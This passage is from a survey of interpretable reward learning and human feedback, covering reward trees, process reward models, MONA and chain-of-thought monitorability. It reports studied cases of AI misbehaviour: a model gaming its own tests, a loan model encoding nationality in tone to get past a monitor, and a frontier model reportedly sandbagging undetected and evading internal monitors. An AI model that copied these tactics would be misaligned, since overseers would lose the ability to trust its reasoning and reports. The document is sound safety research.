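For the maze and the lander, one of the researchers also gave feedback while the agent trained. When the questions stopped after 100 episodes, the agent's true performance gradually declined as it kept optimising a reward that was only partly right. The lander's tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the craft came down too fast. The researcher then spread the same number of questions over 190 episodes for the lander and 300 for the maze. The new lander tree penalised descending faster than 0.55 units. Both agents performed nearly as well as the one trained on the true reward. Each result comes from a single run, but the results are consistent with PASTEL's need for further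 questions as new trees appear.

### Debugging the robot car

The car's reward tree shows why training on the survey answers failed. It correctly gave the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84 units. Farther away, it penalised the car for leaving a corridor about 3.3 units wide, and inside the corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal.

Both mistakes came from the recorded episodes. The car always started facing the same way, so goals straight ahead were easier to reach and most successful cars stayed in the corridor. Many successful cars also turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many failed ones sat facing the goal with an obstacle in the way.

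Because each leaf has its own reward, Bewley and Lecue could track how much the agent earned from each leaf during training. By episode 50, it had learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor. It then settled largely for the moderate rewards inside the corridor and explored little. In one late episode, the car drove straight ahead throughout even though the goal was behind it, yet the episode ranked in the top tenth by learned reward.

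The researchers diagnosed the fault after the policy had failed, but the same tests were visible in the tree before training. They recommend better-balanced recordings or continued questioning. Someone could also delete by hand the tests on the corridor and the direction, which would be structural feedback on the reward.

### Reward trees for flying

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) applied reward trees to three tasks in a simulated fast jet: following another aircraft's straight path, chasing an aircraft that moved erratically, and approaching a runway. They wanted to capture what expert pilots recognise as good flying but can't always put into words. However, all the preferences came from programs with hand-written rewards, and no pilots took part.

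The trees could use 30 features, such as altitude and distance to the other aircraft. Each time the new version of the algorithm grows the tree, it picks the test that leaves the fewest preferences wrongly predicted. It also regrows the tree from scratch after every update, because extending the old tree had locked in early mistakes.

The table shows how much worse the agent did with each learned reward than with the true one. The rewards were learned from 1,000 comparisons of 200 episodes. A value of 0 means that the agent did equally well with both rewards, and 1 means that it did no better than random flying. The values are medians of ten runs.

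| Task | Neural reward model | New tree | Original tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The new trees lost little performance on two tasks and had around 20 leaves. The negative value means agents flew slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because it gave them more guidance during the flight. On two tasks, the new trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the neural models but led to worse flying, so accuracy on comparisons does not reliably predict how good the policy will be.

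The best chase tree had 17 leaves, and reading it showed strengths and flaws that were not visible from its score. The true reward heavily penalised flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree learned exactly that cutoff. Agents trained with the tree flew below 50 in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, since its lowest distance cutoff was 43.3. The reward for one leaf also came from a single time step of one good flight, when the other aircraft was much too far away.

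Bewley and colleagues could trace rewards back to the answers that produced them. For the low-altitude leaf, they found 49 comparisons between a flight that entered it and one that entered the neighbouring leaf, and the simulated judge had preferred the higher flight every time. An engineer who doubted the altitude rule could look at those 49 pairs.

Some tests in the tree used features that the true reward ignores, such as how fast the aircraft approached each other. The agent slightly outperformed one trained on the true reward, so these tests may have helped in this case, even though a careful reader would want to remove them.

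### Differentiable trees and silent misalignment

Tree nodes that test named numeric features don't work for images. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) instead uses soft trees, whose nodes can take pixels as input, and trains them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. After training, the reward can be either the weighted average of all the leaves or the value of the most probable leaf, but only the second option lets a person trace a reward to a few decisions.

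In the cart-pole task, a program preferred episodes in which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The episodes were recorded using random actions, which usually make the pole fall long before the cart reaches that limit. The resulting tree had three nodes, and nearly all its decisions depended on the pole's angle. No node represented the limit on the cart's position.

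Under ordinary conditions, agents trained on the single-leaf reward scored the maximum of 200, and those trained on a neural reward model averaged 156. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted track, these averages fell to 8 and 21, while agents trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the reward is wrong but the behaviour looks right. The neural model had the same fault, but finding it required training a policy and testing it at the edge.

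Trees learned from an existing dataset of preferences for two Atari games had similar faults. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits a brick. An early hit therefore earns reward at every later step, whereas the game awards points for it only once. The Beam Rider tree gave no reward to screens on which an enemy ship had just exploded in a yellow flash, apparently because it did not distinguish them from the yellow screens that appear when the player loses a life.

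The agents trained on the Beam Rider tree hid at one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural reward model did the same, but the researchers had seen no sign of the problem in that model beforehand. The flash is a plausible but unproven cause, because Kalra and Brown left the repair of faulty trees to future work.

These Atari trees also take more interpretation than an altitude cutoff. The researchers sorted screens by how likely a node was to send them left, looked at the two extremes and guessed what the node had learned. A person could easily notice the flash and miss some other difference between the screens.

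The table shows how much using reward trees reduced performance. In the digit tasks, an agent moves across a grid of handwritten digits and earns the value of each one, so the scores are percentages of the best possible return. The Atari scores are averages of the middle half of the results. Each tree column gives the better of two training variants.

| Task | Average of all leaves | Single leaf | Neural reward model |
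|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

On the digits, the readable version lost a few percentage points. It scored about a third as much as the neural model on Breakout and about a quarter as much on Beam Rider. One Breakout tree had a higher ordinary mean than the neural model, 83.5 to 58.3, because of a few very good runs. Kalra and Brown suggest that a single leaf gives too little guidance on difficult tasks, since the reward stays the same until the agent crosses into another leaf. The tree for ten digits was also hard to understand, even with only four levels.

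### Explaining a language model's reward in words

Reward models for language models score a whole response to a prompt, usually without giving a reason. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to describe what the reward model scores highly. This explainer receives two scored responses and names features that might account for the difference in score.

Suppose the explainer suggests that the reward model favours numbered steps. Another language model adds numbered steps to the lower-scoring response and removes them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then trains with direct preference optimisation on pairs in which one explanation passed and the other failed. The feedback comes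 from the reward model, and no humans judge the explanations.

He and colleagues tested the method on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of responses and three explanations for each. The table gives results for one of these models. The last column shows how often the explanations were enough to predict which response the reward model preferred.

| Source of explanations | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both | Predicts preference |
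|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Explainer after imitation | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| Explainer after feedback | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

Feedback clearly made the explanations more faithful, but more than half still failed the two-way test. The rewriter may have caused some of those failures, since adding steps to a text also tends to change its length and tone.

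From 50 pairs scored by another of the reward models, the researchers extracted six habits that could reward style over substance. These included padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking confidence figures. To correct them, they took pairs from a preference dataset, rewrote the worse response to include one of the habits, and trained the reward model to go on preferring the better one. A control model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The scores come from a test of resistance to such tricks:

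| Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement in every case. On a second test, which measured biases in judging, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the difference for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. General judging ability changed by less than two points in either direction.

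People could contribute most by deciding which habits are faults, but He and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.5 to filter the candidates, although they reviewed the AI-assisted material. It isn't always obvious whether a habit is a fault. In their example prompt, a model's accuracy varies by about two percentage points between runs, and a good answer would include that range. A user might therefore want the reward model to value quantified uncertainty when the numbers are real.

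### Tracing a bad response to the preferences behind it

An explanation can also point to the training data, as with the 49 aircraft comparisons. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) look for the comparisons that led a language model to give an unsatisfactory response, then reduce the influence of those comparisons.

The reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and computes a score that is linear in them. For a training comparison, subtracting the rejected response's list from the preferred one's gives a direction that training has taught the model to reward. The method searches for nearby comparisons whose directions, weighted by $\omega_i$, average out to the list for the bad response:

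$$\phi(\text{bad}) = \sum_i \omega_i\left[\phi(\text{preferred}_i) - \phi(\text{rejected}_i)\right], \qquad \omega_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

If a point has no exact match, the method uses the closest point that does. Suppose two comparisons have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the reward model scores their responses 2 and 4 points apart, respectively. Together, the comparisons account for a score of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 for the bad response.

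The method then runs the reward model's training in reverse on the comparisons it has found and fine-tunes the language model on the prompts it answered badly. A penalty keeps its answers to the other prompts close to what they were. Liu and colleagues prefer this to deleting the comparisons and retraining, partly because a comparison that misleads the model on one prompt may be useful on another.

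To find unsatisfactory responses, they scored responses to 500 prompts with a separate reward model and used human evaluation to set the threshold below which a response counted as unsatisfactory. GPT-4 then compared answers to new prompts with those the model gave before reinforcement learning. The correction raised the win rate from 68.0% to 78.5% for a small dialogue model trained with PPO, and from 68.4% to 72.5% for a larger summarisation model. Across all the models, GPT-4 preferred the corrected answers to the uncorrected ones 73% to 81% of the time on the prompts that had produced unsatisfactory responses, and 69% to 75% of the time on all 500. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have made some satisfactory answers slightly worse.

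They treat these gains as evidence that the explanations are correct, but the corrected model also had extra training on prompts already known to cause trouble, which might have helped regardless of which comparisons the method picked. Reversing the training on an equal number of random comparisons would be a stricter test. The equation also explains a single response's score, whereas preferences determine only the differences between scores. A language model gives a bad answer because that answer scores higher than the alternatives for the same prompt, and the comparisons that explain its score may not explain why it scores higher.

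This approach could let people review the comparisons behind a bad answer. An annotator might recognise a mislabelled pair, or a sensible preference that the model had applied too widely. In the experiments, however, the algorithm reversed the comparisons it found without human review.

### A readable reward and an unreadable policy

None of these methods makes the policy itself readable. Bewley and Lecue trained neural networks with two layers of 256 units on their reward trees, and a person who approved every leaf would still not know how the network chooses its actions. In Pong, the reward is simply a point won or lost and needed no correcting, but agents trained on it still learned to follow the opponent's paddle.

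The reward also doesn't show which features the policy should use. A good Pong player has to watch the ball, even though the ball isn't part of the reward. A policy's use of a feature missing from the reward can therefore be justified or unjustified, and comparing the features in the reward with those the policy uses doesn't show which.

Cart-pole is the opposite case. The policy behaved well under ordinary conditions, so people watching clips would have approved of it, but the reward tree lacked a rule that mattered. People who read the reward can catch a missing rule like this one, a rule with the wrong sign (the car's reward for facing away from its goal), or a boundary in the wrong place (the maze's oversized food area). They can catch these errors before training, which took 10 million time steps per run in the Atari games. A corrected reward can also train other agents. Kalra and Brown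 argue that a reward carries over to a robot with a different body, whereas a policy depends on the actions available to the robot that learned it.

The aircraft study narrows the gap, though the paper does not emphasise this, because its agent has no separately trained policy. At every step, the agent tries out sequences of ten actions in a learned model of the jet's motion, scores them with the reward tree and carries out the first action of the best sequence it finds. The tree is therefore part of the decision logic, so if an engineer raised the altitude limit from 50 to 100, the agent would apply the new limit at its next decision, without retraining. A person still couldn't read the motion model, a set of five neural networks, and an error in it could bring the jet too low even if the reward were perfect.

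It is unknown how well people other than the researchers could read these rewards. In the studies of reward trees, the researchers inspected the trees themselves, and they already knew the true reward or the rules of the game. They could see that a limit on the cart's position was missing because they had written that limit into the simulated judge. The 62 people who supplied ratings for Bewley and Lecue's trees had an idea of what they wanted from the robot car, but the survey could not test whether they would spot the tree's mistakes because the researchers built the tree after the survey ended.

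## Language models: feedback on reasoning steps and internal features

A neural network trained on a readable reward still provides no explanation of how it chooses an action. Language models often write one as a series of reasoning steps before the answer. People can read these steps, mark the wrong ones and use the marks for training. This looks much like correcting the tests in a decision tree.

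Here the policy is the language model, its state is the question plus the text written so far, and its action is the next piece of text. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each step of a solution as one action. Feedback on steps can therefore change which steps the model writes, but it changes how the model arrives at its answer only if the model uses the written steps to compute that answer.

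### Right answers from wrong steps

Suppose someone buys 2 packs of 2 batteries and uses 1 battery. To find how many are left, a model adds the number of packs to the number of batteries in each pack, writing "2 + 2 = 4" and then "4 − 1 = 3". The answer is right, but this shortcut works only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. With 3 packs of 4 batteries, the same method would give a starting total of 7 instead of 12.

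Outcome supervision trains a reward model on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision trains it on judgements of the individual steps, and the result is a process reward model. The two give this solution opposite labels:

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 4 − 1 = 3 | Correct | Incorrect, because it follows a mistake |

Uesato and colleagues had human annotators label the reasoning steps in a model's solutions to school-level word problems. The annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

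A process reward model can rank finished solutions or help train the policy. To rank solutions, the researchers generated 96 for each problem and used the model's scores to choose one. To train the policy, they had it write 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. The policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions.

For each of the main models, people also checked the steps of 200 solutions that had correct answers. The last column shows how many contained at least one wrong step.

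| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong steps among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
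| Imitation, then training on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding correct answers produced nearly as many correct answers as imitating human solutions, but with far more faulty reasoning behind them. The lowest rate of faulty reasoning was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system, but it came from a model trained on outcome labels rather than the annotators' step labels. The last four rows are too close to rank. The 3.4% is the average of 0%, the rate if both raters must object to a step, and 6.8%, the rate if one objection is enough.

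Outcome labels did so well because the reward model trained on them learned to recognise correct steps, which its labels did not mark. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may hold only in fields like mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other settings, a bad process could produce a good outcome, as when an assistant gets excellent satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

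### Ranking solutions without changing the policy

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied process supervision to harder mathematics and collected far more human feedback. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions.

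Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the predicted probability that every step is correct, which they calculate by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.90. If one of the five drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.28, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. However, twenty steps at 0.98 give only 0.67, so a long correct solution can score lower than a short one just because it has more steps.

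The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

These tests checked only final answers, so a solution with a faulty step still passed if its answer was correct. Lightman and colleagues also deliberately did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Human feedback therefore changed which solution the system submitted, but not the policy's decisions or its decision logic.

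### Where step labels come from now

People now supply few of the step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* relied on hired annotators, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) proposed automating the labeling because human annotation was hard to scale. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes labels from human annotators, Monte Carlo estimates and tree search. In a Monte Carlo estimate, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts do, the step scores 0.75. Tree search explores the possible continuations more systematically.

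Monte Carlo labels score individual reasoning steps, but all their information comes from final answers. In the battery example, nearly every continuation of "2 + 2 = 4" would subtract 1 and arrive at 3, so the step would score close to 1, although a human annotator would have marked it wrong. A correct step can also get a low score if the model usually makes mistakes later on.

The 2023 human labels are still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a reward model on a fifth of a deduplicated version of PRM800K, mixed with solutions that have only an outcome label. Other recent work moves step-level feedback beyond mathematics:

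- *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that look up documents while answering. Its reward model writes a reason before judging a step, and checks both the logic and whether the retrieved passages support it. These judgements guide a search for better and worse steps, which become preference pairs for training the policy.
- *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a laboratory protocol, names the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol.
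- For agents that carry out tasks, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that nobody can easily say whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate its value from what eventually happens.

Process reward models, which are trained to score reasoning steps, have the same weaknesses as other reward models. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they usually fail on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better on these harder problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on the scores from process reward models can exploit the models' systematic errors without reasoning any better.

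*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with a fixed check where possible. Each operation specifies the kinds of input and output it allows, and a program tests whether the step complies. The check needs no human labels and involves no guessing, but it can only enforce what someone has specified. For example, it would accept "2 + 2 = 5" if the operation were allowed to return any whole number.

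### Approval instead of later results

Even a good judge of steps may not be enough if later rewards also influence earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn an acceptable-looking early step because it makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing later rewards from influencing earlier steps.

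An ordinary agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, with $\gamma$ reducing the weight of distant ones:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right] \right)$$

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$$

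Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer. If $r^A$ equalled the expected return under optimal behaviour, $r^I + r^A$ would equal the $Q^*$ of the regret model and MONA would find an optimal policy.

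One of the experiments involved programming. A language model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code, which earned a reward for passing those tests. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem, and this score had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. The table uses invented scores:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for code | Total under ordinary training | Reward for writing the tests under MONA |
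|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| One easy test repeated ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the repeated test by 0.30, while MONA favours neither option. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training learned to repeat one easy test. For a sorting problem, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a function that sorted the list. Across the problems, the MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

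The tie in the last column also shows the limits of this result. MONA only removed the incentive to stop writing varied tests. It did not teach the model to write them, since nothing rewarded variety, so a model that began with repetitive tests would have had little incentive to improve. The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to make a visible difference.

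### Nationality hidden in the tone of a summary

Another experiment tested whether people could rely on a model's written reasoning. A language model had to summarise the relevant facts in each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only that summary. A second language model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

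Farquhar and colleagues biased the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The sign of the applicant's income minus expenses matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

| Measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
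|---|---|---|
| Average points per decision | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Penalty for mentioning nationality, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Score after swapping the nationalities | Much lower | Almost unchanged |

The ordinary model beat the 0.4 limit without triggering the monitor because it conveyed the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When it called her English, the summary stressed that she had very little disposable income. An annotator who saw only one of these summaries would probably approve of it.

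Swapping the nationalities exposed the problem, just as freezing the opponent did in Pong. MONA prevented the hidden signal because the reward for the final decision no longer influenced how the model wrote its summary.

The monitor does not seem to have caused the hiding. In one run, a sign error made the monitor reward mentions of nationality rather than penalize them, yet the ordinary model still used tone instead. The researchers suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training.

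### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection disappeared when approval was based on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The summaries soon encoded the applicant's nationality again, because a slanted tone made the frozen model more likely to make the rewarded decision.

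Monte Carlo step labels work in much the same way, since they also judge a step by how a model finishes from there. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out several automated labelling methods for this reason. Monte Carlo labels are the cheapest step-level feedback to produce, but they are unsuitable for MONA, which needs an overseer to judge in advance whether a step looks sensible.

That overseer doesn't have to be perfect. In a small grid world, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that behaved as intended, then added random errors. Agents often still behaved as intended, although with larger errors they had to plan several steps ahead to perform well. Very noisy approval led to more reward hacking (earning high reward for behaviour the designers didn't want) than no approval. These errors were random, however, and a human overseer might be fooled by the same persuasive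 step every time.

No people gave feedback in any of these experiments; language models or calculated values took the overseer's place. MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent trained with MONA also couldn't easily learn a move that is excellent but looks like a mistake to every expert, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for more capable ones.

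### Preferences applied to internal representations

Another group of methods uses preferences to change the network's internal activity instead of to judge its text. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAHF, a method that looks for patterns in these numbers that correspond to what people prefer, then transforms the representations to change the model's behaviour. Earlier work of this kind often targeted a single concept, while RAHF aims to cover a broad range of preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that it works well.

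A simple version of the idea would average the model's representations of preferred responses, subtract the average for rejected ones, and add some of the difference to its representations as it writes. This changes the model's computation directly, but the difference is a list of numbers, and a person can't tell from it whether the model has become more honest or only more polite.

Sparse features make such changes easier to read. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation $h$ as a sum of directions taken from a large dictionary:

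$$h \approx \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Each feature $k$ has a direction $d_k$ and a strength $f_k$. The features are sparse, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero for any given word. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. A word in a medical answer might have a strength of 4 for "bulleted list", 2 for "medicine" and 1 for "expressing uncertainty". Raising the first from 4 to 6 adds $2d_{\text{list}}$ to the representation and leaves the other two strengths unchanged.

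In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) use preference data to train a small add-on network, called an adapter, that adjusts the strengths of a language model's internal features. The researchers can see which features the adapter uses. They show mathematically that such adjustments can approximate the changes in behaviour that ordinary training after the initial stage produces. They also test how much different features contribute to the adapter's success.

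The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with features for concepts such as honesty. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewarded good presentation as a proxy for quality. This fits the biases that RewardExplainer found in reward models, such as higher scores for padding and polished wording.

The result doesn't prove that people care more about formatting than honesty, because formatting can affect every response, while honesty may differ in only a few of the pairs people compare. The adapter is also a readable substitute for ordinary training, which can change the network in ways that the features don't capture. The features' names are interpretations, like the guesses about what the nodes of the Atari reward trees had learned.

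This training acts on the network's internals, but the preferences it uses are still outcome feedback. The data records which response was better, and the algorithm selects which features to adjust. The feedback becomes structural when a person reviews the adjusted features and rejects some of them, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent in Pong. For example, someone could block the adapter from using formatting features and retrain it, although it might then learn another shortcut, such as confident wording.

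### Written steps and the computation behind the answer

Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activity. Suppose a language model drives the car from the earlier example and writes, "The light is red, so I will brake." A rater approves, and training makes that sentence more likely. The network may still decide to brake because the brake lamps ahead are lit, and in rush-hour traffic the car would behave the same way in either case.

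A scene with a red light and dark brake lamps would show this, as with trees A and B. Someone could also change the sentence to "The light is green" and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the decision did not depend on that sentence. If it does, the sentence has some influence, but other things may also affect the decision.

Requiring the model to base its answer only on the text does not solve the problem. The loan model made its decision from the summary alone, but this bottleneck still carried information that the words did not openly state. In Pong, removing the opponent from the list of objects left no way to pass on such information, because each remaining input had a fixed, narrow meaning, whereas sentences can convey a great deal through tone, order and emphasis.

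Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Companies use automated monitors to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the text the model produces while working towards an answer. Monitorability is how well this works. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that one advantage of process supervision is that it rewards models for reasoning that people endorse. But rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it less informative.

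OpenAI has investigated cases in which it accidentally graded the chain of thought during some of the training for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that language models used as graders had read the chain of thought, and that their scores influenced the reward. The reviewer, an outside researcher, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the grading had not damaged monitorability.

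OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

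OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text the way the loan model did. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. In other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. By these measures, the model's behaviour improved while its written reasoning became weaker evidence of how it reached its decisions. Because a monitor that reads the chain of thought may miss some misbehaviour, OpenAI tests the monitors separately and wants auditing methods that do not depend on the written reasoning.

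Changes in architecture could widen the gap. Fortune (2026) reported experts' concerns about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before writing anything down. The experts worried less about Astra itself becoming harder to monitor than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. Annotators would then have no written steps to label.

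A decision tree policy does not have this gap, because the tests people read are the ones that choose the action. This holds even when a language model helps write the tree, as in the Overcooked system with two readable trees. The model's explanation for a rule may be unfaithful, but people can check the rule itself.

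## Whether people prefer the logic that helps them

People who can read a rule can still misjudge it. Methods that let people choose, edit or veto decision logic assume that people judge it well enough to improve it. Experiments with real participants have tested parts of this assumption by checking whether people understand a policy best in the form they like best, and whether they notice when their own feedback has made a policy worse.

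### One driving policy in four forms

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 online workers the policy of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The policy was a full decision tree of depth three. Each person saw it in one of four forms:

- a diagram of the tree
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
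- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program of if-else statements in pseudocode.

All four forms describe the same policy completely and correctly, so the groups read different descriptions of a car that drove the same way.

Participants first watched a one-minute video that ended with the car either reaching a finish line or crashing. The same policy drove in both versions. They then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options such as moving right and speeding up. After receiving the explanation, they answered the same four questions again. They also rated their confidence in each answer, from 0.2 to 1. The main score is the improvement in their answers, weighted by confidence:

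$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c^{\text{after}}_i\,\delta^{\text{after}}_i - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c^{\text{before}}_i\,\delta^{\text{before}}_i$$

Here $c$ is the confidence, and $\delta$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who switches from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.4 points. Someone who repeats a wrong answer and raises their confidence from 0.4 to 1 loses 0.6 points.

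At the end, participants rated the explained agent for usefulness, ease of use and trust, and reported their attitude toward it and their intention to use it. The table lists the significant differences between the forms.

| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Correct answers out of four, with the explanation | Tree above modified text by 1.26 and above basic text by 1.14 |
| Improvement score, from −8 to 8 | Tree above modified text by 2.52; program above modified text by 1.41 |
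| Perceived usefulness | Modified text above tree and program |
| Perceived ease of use | Tree and both texts above program |
| Intention to use | Modified text above program |
| Trust | None |

People given the modified text rated it more useful than people given the tree rated theirs, but they predicted the car's actions less well. Usefulness was the only rating that differed significantly between the two, and people did not find the tree significantly harder to use. The paper's summary, that people found text more usable than trees, suggests a broader difference.

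Each person in this experiment saw only one form, so nobody chose between them either. Someone who had seen both might have recognised that the tree helped more.

### What happens when a system follows the preference

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had 30 people use and rank several forms of explanation. Participants directed a simulated car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants could recognize these because the explanation included an irrelevant feature, such as the weather.

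Participants liked sentences best and trees least. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted images. Trees took the longest to read but led to the fewest consecutive mistakes, perhaps because people could more easily see what they had missed the last time.

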